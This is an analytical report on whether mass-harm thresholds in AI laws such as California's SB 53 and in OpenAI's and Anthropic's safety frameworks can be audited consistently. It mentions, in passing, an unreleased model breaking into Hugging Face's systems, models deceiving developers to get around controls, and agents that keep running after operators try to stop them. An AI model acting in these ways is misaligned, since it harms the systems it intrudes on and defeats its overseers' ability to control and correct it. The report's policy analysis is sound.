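# Mass-harm thresholds in AI safety frameworks: can they be measured and audited?

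## What a mass-harm threshold is and what would make it auditable

A mass-harm threshold is a stated amount of death, injury or economic damage that marks off the most serious risks from artificial intelligence. Such thresholds appear in laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and in developers' safety frameworks, the published documents that set out which severe risks a company assesses, how, and what it does about them. California's SB 53 (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, contains a typical threshold. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with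 a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an AI agent, running unsupervised, locks the computers of a hospital group, and 60 more patients than usual die there over the next month. One auditor attributes all 60 extra deaths to the attack and finds that the harm crossed the mass-harm threshold. A second auditor, using the same records, attributes 35 to the attack and 25 to a bad flu season, and finds the harm below the threshold (assuming no survivors were seriously injured, which the auditors could also dispute). Neither has misread the act. A law or framework built on such a number works only if two independent auditors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. If they would not, someone has to work out what the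 drafters left open.

Companies wrote mass-harm thresholds before legislators did. Anthropic released its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. That December, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or severe harm to "many individuals". California's first bill, SB 1047, followed in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, summarised the bill's "critical harm" as an unspecified number of mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Moses (2026) recounts in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Newsom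 then convened a working group, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to write that group's recommendations into law. A 2025 draft of SB 53 before the same Assembly committee set the threshold at more than 100 people, and the final act lowered it to more than 50. New York's legislators made nearly the same change to their RAISE Act, from 100 or more people to more than 50, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. Of the three state laws enacted so far, only SB 53 is in force, and it has been since 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety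 Law* (2026) dates its framework and audit duties to 2028.

### Harm, capability and risk

People in AI safety use "threshold" to mean several things, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, and a risk threshold as a limit on that combination. Its template for AI is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. US aviation already uses a risk threshold, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

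A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, not by victims or losses, and triggers extra safeguards once the model can do it. For instance, OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model "medium" on cybersecurity if it made attackers more productive on key tasks by a set margin, such as more than twice the time saved.

A harm threshold specifies only an amount of harm, such as harm to 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 combines such an amount with a likelihood, but describes the likelihood in words, as "foreseeable and material". The result is something like a risk threshold in which only the harm has a number.

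Companies have confused risk thresholds with capability thresholds. OpenAI called its 2023 levels risk thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues point out that they were capability thresholds because OpenAI defined them by capabilities. They also identify a risk threshold in a 2018 Google principle against building AI applications likely to cause overall harm, though they call it "very vague".

An underlying problem is that thresholds rely on proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for the harm itself. Koessler and colleagues describe a chain that runs from training compute to capabilities to risk. Developers can measure training compute easily and early, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capabilities are a better proxy but harder to measure. Risk is what matters most, but estimates of it remain highly unreliable. SB 53 uses both ends of the chain, since it covers only models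 trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and defines mass harm in terms of deaths.

Test scores are the usual proxy for capabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposed minimum standard for cyber risk on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Two auditors could rerun that test and compare results if they first agreed on the details. Performance on the simulated network improved by up to 59% when testers let models use 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) instead of 10 million, so an auditor who allowed fewer tokens might well pass a model that another would fail.

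But to turn a score of 6 in 10 into a number of casualties, someone has to estimate how many attackers would get hold of the model, what they would target and how good the defences are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible and neglect these factors. Neglecting them can make estimates of harm too high or too low. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company which ignores likelihood may set its capability thresholds too strictly, because the people who would misuse the model may never gain access to it.

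### Looking forward and looking back

A harm threshold can do two different jobs. The first is to define, before anything has gone wrong, which risks a developer has to consider. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they apply mitigations, and how they review those assessments and mitigations before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. At this stage, the 50 people in the threshold are hypothetical, and the evidence consists of tests, models of how an attack might unfold, and expert judgement.

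After an event, the same number is used to decide whether the event leads to a report, a penalty or liability. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The evidence at this stage is death certificates, logs and insurance claims.

Estimating the risk of future mass harm and determining whether a model caused past harm are different jobs, and an auditor who is good at one may be no use at the other. No one can observe the risk directly. If a developer judges a mass-casualty attack unlikely and a year passes without one, that is weak evidence for the judgement, since most years would pass without one even if the developer was badly wrong. The cause of past harm is a matter of fact, but the people with the best records may be the developer and the victims, who want opposite verdicts.

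SB 53 also makes its threshold harder to apply to past harm by defining catastrophic risk as foreseeable and material. Read literally, this definition requires an official looking at 60 deaths to establish both that the model materially contributed to them and that the risk was foreseeable. Two officials could agree on every death and still disagree about foreseeability. In practice, the act has other reporting requirements that avoid this problem. For example, a developer that loses control of a model must report it if even one person is hurt, whether or not the count reaches 50.

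SB 1047 would have put more weight on both uses. The June 2024 text barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, so a model's release would have depended on a forecast about mass casualties. The bill reserved damages and court-ordered shutdowns for cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It also required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". This duty mixes the two uses, because the incident has already happened, perhaps without hurting anyone, but whether it must be reported depends on a claim about the future. There is good reason to want such a rule, since near misses are worth knowing about, but it is probably the hardest kind to audit.

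### A six-part test

When two auditors cannot agree, they lack what their profession calls suitable criteria. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, requires such criteria before an auditor can take on a job. The accountancy body ICAEW lists the characteristics that make criteria suitable, including completeness and reliability. Criteria are complete if they omit no relevant factor that could affect the conclusion. They are reliable, roughly, if different practitioners measuring the same thing in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. ICAEW also cautions that criteria a regulator prescribes for its own purposes may not suit anyone else, a warning that applies to statutes.

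For a mass-harm threshold, completeness and reliability come down to six things that the drafter has to fix.

1. The quantity counted. This means deaths, injuries, dollars or some mixture, with a rule for what goes in. Dollars are less simple than they look. SB 53 counts damage to property, whereas the estimate of global cybercrime damage that Anterola and colleagues use, about $500 billion a year, includes spending on defence.
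2. The boundary of the event. Someone has to say where one incident stops and the next begins. SB 1047 let damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure add up over "multiple related incidents", while SB 53 requires a single incident. A campaign of a thousand attacks that each destroy $2 million of property could therefore cross the line in the vetoed bill and miss a line set at twice the money in the act that replaced it, if each attack counts as its own incident.
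3. The causal rule. A model may be the sole cause of a harm, one necessary cause among several, or a convenience that saved the attacker a weekend. The rule has to settle which of these is enough.
4. The baseline, meaning what the harm is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. A model can add a great deal of risk compared with a world without AI and almost none compared with a rival that is already on sale.
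5. The likelihood that is too high. A rule that applies only to past events can do without this. A rule about future ones cannot, because almost any capable model could contribute to 50 deaths with some probability.
6. The consequence of crossing. It might be a report, a safeguard, a halt to deployment or a fine, and the drafter has to attach it to this threshold and not to some other one nearby.

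A threshold that leaves something unspecified can still be useful, for example in getting a company to consider pandemics before spam. But an auditor will have to decide what the missing part should be, and another auditor may decide differently.

### Arsenic and "many individuals"

The US limit on arsenic in drinking water specifies all six. The Environmental Protection Agency's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001) set an enforceable limit of 0.01 milligrams per litre, or 10 micrograms. The quantity is a concentration. The boundary is a sampling point where water enters the distribution system, and a running annual average at that point. A supplier with a result above the limit must sample every quarter. If four quarterly results are 8, 14, 9 and 5 micrograms, the average is 9 and the supplier complies, despite the 14. If they are 8, 16, 12 and 12, the average is 12 and the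 supplier is in violation. An inspector who doubts the figures can take more samples; EPA training slides from 2015 show treatment vessels with sampling ports at several stages.

The EPA kept the causal rule and the baseline simple by applying the limit to the water itself. It doesn't matter whether the arsenic came from a factory or from the local rock, and nobody has to estimate how much would have been there anyway. Auditors also don't have to estimate the likelihood of harm, because the EPA made a single decision for everyone about how much risk to tolerate. It made that decision when it set the enforceable limit at 10 parts per billion rather than at zero, which is its unenforced health goal.

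The arsenic limit therefore passes, but as a proxy, because the waterworks measures arsenic concentration instead of counting cancers. A public body worked out the link between concentration and disease in advance and took responsibility for it, so the auditor needs only a laboratory measurement. This is a somewhat unfair standard for AI. Arsenic is a single substance that harms people slowly and steadily, and regulators could study its victims before they set the limit. Mass harm from AI would be rare and sudden, and AI systems change every few months.

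OpenAI's 2023 definition does badly on the same test. It covers "any risk which could result in" hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage or severe harm to many individuals. It doesn't specify how many individuals, a time period, a place or a baseline, and any probability above zero satisfies "could". The framework does attach a consequence, since OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigations, but that consequence depends on the capability levels rather than on the harm. OpenAI acknowledged that its levels and thresholds were "speculative".

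In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI replaced "many individuals" with "thousands of people". That helps with the first part of the test but not with most of the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 20% for defining its risk tolerance, because "thousands" was still unspecific and nothing explicitly linked the harm definition to the capability thresholds. The missing link seems the more serious fault. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A rough harm definition might then be good enough, as long as the company had written down how it got from that definition to its capability thresholds. Vague wording will be a bigger problem once the Illinois audits begin, because auditors there will check each company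 against its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains.

At least one group of outside reviewers has had to define severe harm for itself. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of a Google DeepMind safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. The argument depended on the term "severe harm", but the reviewers found no definition of it. They looked at New York's law, with its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and at a British government scale that defines severe harm as 101 to 1,000 deaths, casualties in the thousands, or billions of pounds in damage. They settled on more than $1 billion in damage, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Another team could just as sensibly have chosen New York's figure of 50 people. That team would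 then count an accident that killed 75 people and did little other damage as severe harm, while the original reviewers would not.

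## What company frameworks specify

OpenAI has two safety frameworks in force, and they define mass harm differently. The older Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI published the newer Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers, among other things, the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of "property damages or losses", in a single incident. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and presented the newer document as an application of it to particular regulations.

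### Forty times the people, two hundred times the dollars

In the Preparedness Framework, "thousands" of people must mean at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars must mean at least $200 billion. These thresholds are at least 40 and 200 times higher than the Frontier Governance Framework's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. An AI-assisted attack on a port that killed 300 people and destroyed $5 billion of property would cause six times the deaths and five times the damage specified in the Frontier Governance Framework. It would reach at most 15% of the Preparedness Framework's casualty threshold and 2.5% of its damage threshold.

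OpenAI uses the higher bar because it wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and because it has other safety measures for many harms below that level. This is a sensible way to decide where to put researchers. OpenAI warns in the newer document that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. But both documents use the phrase "severe harm", so an auditor who finds it in an OpenAI safety report will have to ask which document's definition applies.

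The documents also weigh casualties against money differently. If the two halves of each definition are meant to mark equally bad events, $1 billion for 50 deaths is $20 million per death, while $200 billion for 2,000 casualties is $100 million per casualty. OpenAI probably intended neither figure. But a purely financial disaster must be five times larger, relative to a deadly one, to count under the Preparedness Framework than under the other definition.

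OpenAI's newer document names fatalities, while California's law also counts serious injuries. A chemical release that killed 10 people and blinded 80 would have 90 victims under the law but only 10 under OpenAI's wording. An auditor could reasonably include the injuries anyway, because OpenAI presents the document as its account of how it manages catastrophic risks as California defines them. The word "including" before the 50 fatalities also makes them an example of severe harm, not its limit. Another auditor could just as reasonably apply the 50-fatality figure as written.

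Thresholds for economic harm have the same problem. An attack that froze card payments for a week could cost shops $3 billion in lost sales without destroying anything. The Preparedness Framework counts economic damage of any kind, but $3 billion is far below its threshold. That sum exceeds the Frontier Governance Framework's threshold, but whether lost sales count depends on whether "property" applies to "losses" as well as to "damages".

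The newer document's lower number does not make it stricter in every case. If a group used a model to plan 100 separate poisonings that killed 30 people each, the 3,000 deaths would meet the older document's threshold of "thousands", but no single incident would exceed the newer document's threshold of 50.

### How OpenAI chooses the risks it tracks

The Preparedness Framework does not apply to everything that could kill thousands of people. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which the company drew up partly from Meta's Frontier AI Framework:

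- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area leads to harm on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that type of attacker or at that cost, using existing tools (such as those of 2021) and no frontier AI.
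- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

The three areas that currently qualify are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of AI to speed up AI research). Only one of the five criteria concerns the amount of harm, so an enormous risk can still fail to qualify.

OpenAI's list of tracked capabilities partly reflects what it is able to test, and nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Although they can kill thousands, OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological capabilities in a separate group of "Research Categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. It explains that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to obtain, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. Tracking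 only measurable capabilities is convenient for an auditor, since everything on the list comes with a test.

The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable partly serves as an event boundary. It would probably exclude a chatbot whose bad medical advice led to thousands of deaths over a decade, if doctors and regulators could have corrected it along the way. OpenAI also leaves political persuasion out of the framework because it does not fit the criteria, and handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations. The Frontier Governance Framework does include harmful manipulation as a category, but OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory, and neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion is an obvious measure of the harm from a manipulated election.

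"Net new" sets a baseline. Fixing it at 2021 prevents a developer from making each model look harmless by comparing it with the slightly weaker one before. But the baseline will get harder to apply, because testing what a novice could do with the tools of 2021 requires a control group that does not use AI, and AI is now part of ordinary search engines.

OpenAI departs from that baseline in parts of the document. It judges AI self-improvement against its own researchers' productivity in 2024. When it decides whether safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the release, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective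 than the competitor. An auditor checking such a decision would need good evidence about the competitor, which is not the auditor's client.

### From the harm to the decision

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses the number of casualties to build threat models, which are accounts of how a severe harm could happen. It derives two capability thresholds from these models, and the thresholds, not the number itself, trigger safeguards. An AI model that reaches the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. One that reaches "Critical" opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards even during development.

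In biology and chemistry, for example, OpenAI classes a model as High if it gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, towards making a known threat. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The panel weighs them with other evidence in what the company calls a "holistic judgment" and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

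No one has to estimate a number of deaths at any point in this process. OpenAI describes the harm that goes with each threshold, but not on one scale. For Critical biological capability, it mentions millions of deaths, about a thousand times the figure in its own definition. For High, it refers only to more likely and more frequent attacks. For AI self-improvement, it mentions no casualties, because the danger is that AI research will outpace human oversight. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for self-improvement, according to the passages of the company's safety assessment reproduced in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An auditor could examine all of that finding without knowing whether "severe harm" meant 50 people or 2,000.

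Comparing the two frameworks gives the best evidence that the number of deaths only marks the scope. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for every type of risk except harmful manipulation, which has none yet. Tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical weapons repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and those for cyberattacks are nearly as close. So OpenAI lowered the specified number of deaths by a factor of at least 40 but left the capability thresholds roughly unchanged.

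There could be a good reason for this. With contagious diseases, an attack may either fail or spread widely, in which case a threshold that covers an attack on thousands would usually also cover an attack on 50. The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, where damage can increase gradually. A model that could help criminals cause $1 billion of damage might be much less capable than one that could help them cause $200 billion. One would expect a framework concerned with the smaller sum to have an earlier threshold, or at least an explanation of why it doesn't need one, but the tier descriptions contain neither.

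Here is how the two documents do on the six-part test:

| Part of the test | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | More than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses, as examples of severe harm |
| Event boundary | No set incident or period, but the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable | A single incident |
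| Causal rule | Frontier AI enables an outcome that was out of reach without it | The model materially contributes |
| Baseline | Tools of 2021 for biology and chemistry, 2024 for AI research, other companies' models when judging safeguards | Tools of 2021 for Tier 2 biology and chemistry, public resources for the lowest tiers |
| Likelihood that is too high | In words: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | In words: remaining risk must be within "acceptable levels" |
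| Consequence | Capability thresholds trigger safeguards or a halt; the number sets the scope | Capability tiers and remaining risk decide deployment; the number sets the scope |

The causal rules could lead to opposite conclusions about the same crime. For example, an attacker who could have succeeded with the tools of 2021 might use a model to save three months of work. The outcome would not be net new, so it would not be the kind of risk that OpenAI designed the Preparedness Framework to track. But the time saved might well be a material contribution.

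Both documents leave the likelihood to judgement. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires a report on each set of safeguards, with evidence of how well they work and an assessment of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once they are in place. OpenAI also sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for High models "super vague" and describes the level of assurance needed as very unclear. That seems right, because one reviewer could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of 2,000 deaths while another insisted on 1 in 100,000, and both would be applying the framework as written.

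OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes slightly closer to a proper risk threshold. In it, OpenAI commits to estimating both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company will not deploy the model without further safeguards, but the framework does not specify what level is acceptable. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but their descriptions use phrases such as "substantial capability uplift" and "reasonably hardened targets", which two testers could easily interpret differently.

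Two of OpenAI's practices would help an auditor. The company has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. An auditor can therefore ask what evidence would have ruled it out, which is easier than proving that a model is dangerous. OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning might fail. An auditor could establish that one of those conditions later occurred and that the company did nothing, without estimating any deaths.

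The frameworks also differ on models used only inside the company. The Preparedness Framework covers significant AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally and that are a substantial advance in capability. It also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own, before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An accident during internal testing could therefore fall under one framework but not the other, regardless of the number of victims.

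### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI told reporters on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had early evidence that another of its models, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In a post the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI committed only to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. The post contains no new definition of severe harm.

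OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices, but did not make clear whether this would be the revised Preparedness Framework or a separate document. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its November models, still follows the tracked categories and the High and Critical levels. The April 2025 definition therefore seems to still apply.

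The delay matters because OpenAI said in that version that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. The version also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards to a Critical standard. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI described stronger safeguards and paused some of its work, so it would be wrong to say it ignored the rule. But it described those safeguards in separate posts, so an auditor checking compliance would first have to decide which of them count as the standard.

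Some of the newer commitments are easier to check than anything in either harm definition. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying behaviour by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Two auditors with the same logs should agree on whether OpenAI met these commitments. They would find it harder to agree on whether it followed the general rule in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which is to ask at each stage of development whether the company's combined protections are "sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access.

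### Anthropic and the case against a number

Anthropic, by contrast, declines to define "catastrophic risk" numerically in the third major version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and uses the term in its plain meaning. It addresses the numbers in the statutes in a separate compliance document. The policy's only marker of severity is a comparison with COVID-19.

OpenAI's two frameworks support this approach. The later one divides the number of deaths by 40 but keeps the same biological thresholds, which suggests that the number contributed little. Forecasts of mass harm are also far too rough to distinguish a risk of 45 deaths from a risk of 55. Companies would learn more from other questions, such as whether a novice could follow the model's instructions.

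The plain meaning of "catastrophe" is much less useful after something has gone wrong. If an attack on a hospital group causes 60 deaths, some people would call it a catastrophe and others a serious crime, and a dictionary definition isn't precise enough to resolve the disagreement. Comparing the attack with COVID-19 doesn't help either. The pandemic killed millions, so the comparison makes clear that another event on that scale would count, but leaves open everything between 60 deaths and several million. The pandemic's death toll is also debatable, since estimates of excess deaths are millions higher than the number of deaths that governments reported.

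Both companies keep the statutory numbers in one document and their own view of catastrophe in another, which could affect what outsiders audit. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework, which uses the 50-fatality figure, as its official framework under California's law. In Illinois, auditors will check each company against its own framework. If OpenAI designates the same document there, auditors may have no reason to examine the Preparedness Framework, which puts the figure in the thousands, even though OpenAI used that framework to decide that Astra was Critical.

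Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon may not set their mass-harm thresholds where OpenAI or Anthropic does. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists features that companies' policies share, such as conditions for halting development and rules on when to run tests. But METR cautions that each policy reflects a distinct approach to managing risk. Companies that all commit to halting development may still disagree about how many deaths would justify it.

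## What laws and bills specify

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, which California legislators first wrote for SB 53. A court ruling on one phrase in one state would probably influence how auditors read it in the other two. The California Legislature left most of the words around the definition's two numbers undefined, so the definition is less precise than the numbers make it look.

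### The wording of SB 53

A risk must be "foreseeable and material" to count. The act doesn't specify who has to foresee it, and a developer's own biologists might anticipate an attack that a reasonable outsider would not. "Material" presumably excludes tiny risks, but the act sets no minimum probability. Suppose a company estimates that its model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. One auditor might call that risk immaterial because it equals one expected death every ten years, while another might consider any realistic route to 1,000 deaths material.

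The act then uses "materially" in a different sense, to describe how much the model contributed to the harm, but doesn't specify how much help is enough. If a cult spent two years making a nerve agent and a model fixed one failed reaction, the importance of that help would depend on whether the cult's chemists could have fixed the reaction themselves.

The act doesn't define the "serious injury" that counts towards its threshold of 51 casualties. Elsewhere it refers to "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", also without defining them. Since legislators wrote "bodily" and "physical" there but not in the threshold, a lawyer could argue that severe psychological harm counts towards the 51. If an attack killed 40 people and left 15 others with lasting trauma but no wounds, whether it met the threshold would depend on that argument.

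Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data and stolen cryptocurrency should both count towards the $1 billion. Falls in share prices do not count, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the near-final bill. This exclusion will help auditors, because a hacked company's shares can fall for many reasons. But other intangible property is also hard to value. If thieves copy a drug company's secret formula, the company still has it, and its loss could be anything from nothing to years of future profits.

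No one has the job of keeping these numbers up to date. California's Department of Technology must review each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", and must consider how easily outsiders can verify which companies the act covers. The act doesn't require a similar review of the definition of "catastrophic risk". At 3% inflation, $1 billion in 2036 will be worth about $740 million in today's money, so the financial threshold will gradually get stricter.

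The phrase "single incident" replaced "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which was the bill's wording in July 2025, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the earlier wording, an auditor could have added up the victims of a gang that attacked 400 hospitals in the same way over a year. A court might take the deletion as a sign that legislators did not want to count all the victims of a campaign together. That still wouldn't settle whether one piece of malware that reaches 400 hospitals in a weekend is a single incident.

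### Which disasters count

SB 53 applies only if the model did one of the things on its list, however many people die, and the list has large gaps. If a gang used a model to shut down a power grid, directed it at every step and killed 200 people, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, because the cyberattack clause requires conduct with no meaningful human oversight. The final wording is narrower than the July version, which covered models that "assist in" a cyberattack and crimes that involved limited human intervention.

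Accidents mostly fall outside the definition too. If a model running a water-treatment plant got a chemical dose wrong and killed 60 people, it would not have committed a cyberattack or escaped anyone's control. A human who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, but the list contains only murder, assault, extortion and theft. An auditor would also have to decide what counts as murder by a model, since murder usually depends on the killer's state of mind.

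SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public can find, in a substantially similar form, somewhere other than a foundation model (a large model with many uses). This baseline is strict in one respect, because a company can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same information. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines scattered material. If 40 journal articles each contain one step of a recipe for a toxin and a model puts the steps in order, auditors could disagree about whether the recipe is public information or something new. The exclusion also seems to cover only information, so it doesn't obviously protect a developer whose model works out from a photograph why an experiment failed.

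Lawful activity by the federal government is also excluded. An auditor may have no way to tell whether a military operation was lawful, because the evidence could be secret.

The final exclusion covers harm from a model working with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. On a plain reading this is redundant, since the definition already requires a material contribution. It may be meant to reassure companies whose models run inside other firms' products. But courts usually try to give every clause of a statute some effect, so a developer's lawyers might argue that the causal test is harder to meet when other software is involved.

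### Duties that depend on the definition

Most of the duties in SB 53 depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, though some, such as publishing a model's release date and intended uses, do not. The definition determines what large developers' frameworks must cover and which risk assessments developers must summarise when they release a new model. The law also protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

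None of this directly prohibits the release of a dangerous model. A developer sets its own capability thresholds, and an official doesn't need to estimate deaths to check whether the developer followed its framework. The definition of catastrophic risk matters more for the rule against false statements, which applies to both large and small frontier developers. To challenge a company's claim that its model poses no catastrophic risk, an official has to decide what counts as a material risk of 51 casualties. The act makes such claims harder to challenge by excusing statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

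Earlier versions of the bill would have allowed more outside scrutiny. In July 2025 the committee proposed annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The bill also required developers to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, which is close to requiring them to say whether two auditors would agree. By September, legislators had removed the audits to address opponents' concerns, and had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final act doesn't mention reproducibility.

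### Incidents with and without victims

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same four. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has a similar list but requires harm for only one.

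| Incident | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted, RAISE Act and SB 315 | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission | No harm needed | Death or bodily injury | No harm needed |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| A developer loses control of a model | Death, bodily injury or financial damage | Death or bodily injury | No harm needed |
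| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | No harm needed | No harm needed, but the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as the state laws |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under the state laws, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. This seems a mistake, because the authorities need a warning before the thief uses the model.

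Theft of model weights is also much easier to verify than a death toll. It happens to one company, on a date that investigators can often establish, and access logs and network traffic may show who copied what. Auditors don't need to know how many people would have died anyway, or whether two attacks were part of the same incident. Loss of control is easier to verify for some of the same reasons, since an agent that keeps running after its operators try to stop it will usually leave a record.

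These triggers can also be hard to verify, because the developer holds the logs and a skilled thief may have edited them. Their wording is broad too. "Unauthorized access" could include access by a contractor whose permission expired the day before. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines "loss of control", so an agent that ignores a stop command for ten seconds might qualify. For a duty to report, though, a few trivial reports seem acceptable if they mean hearing about a serious theft early.

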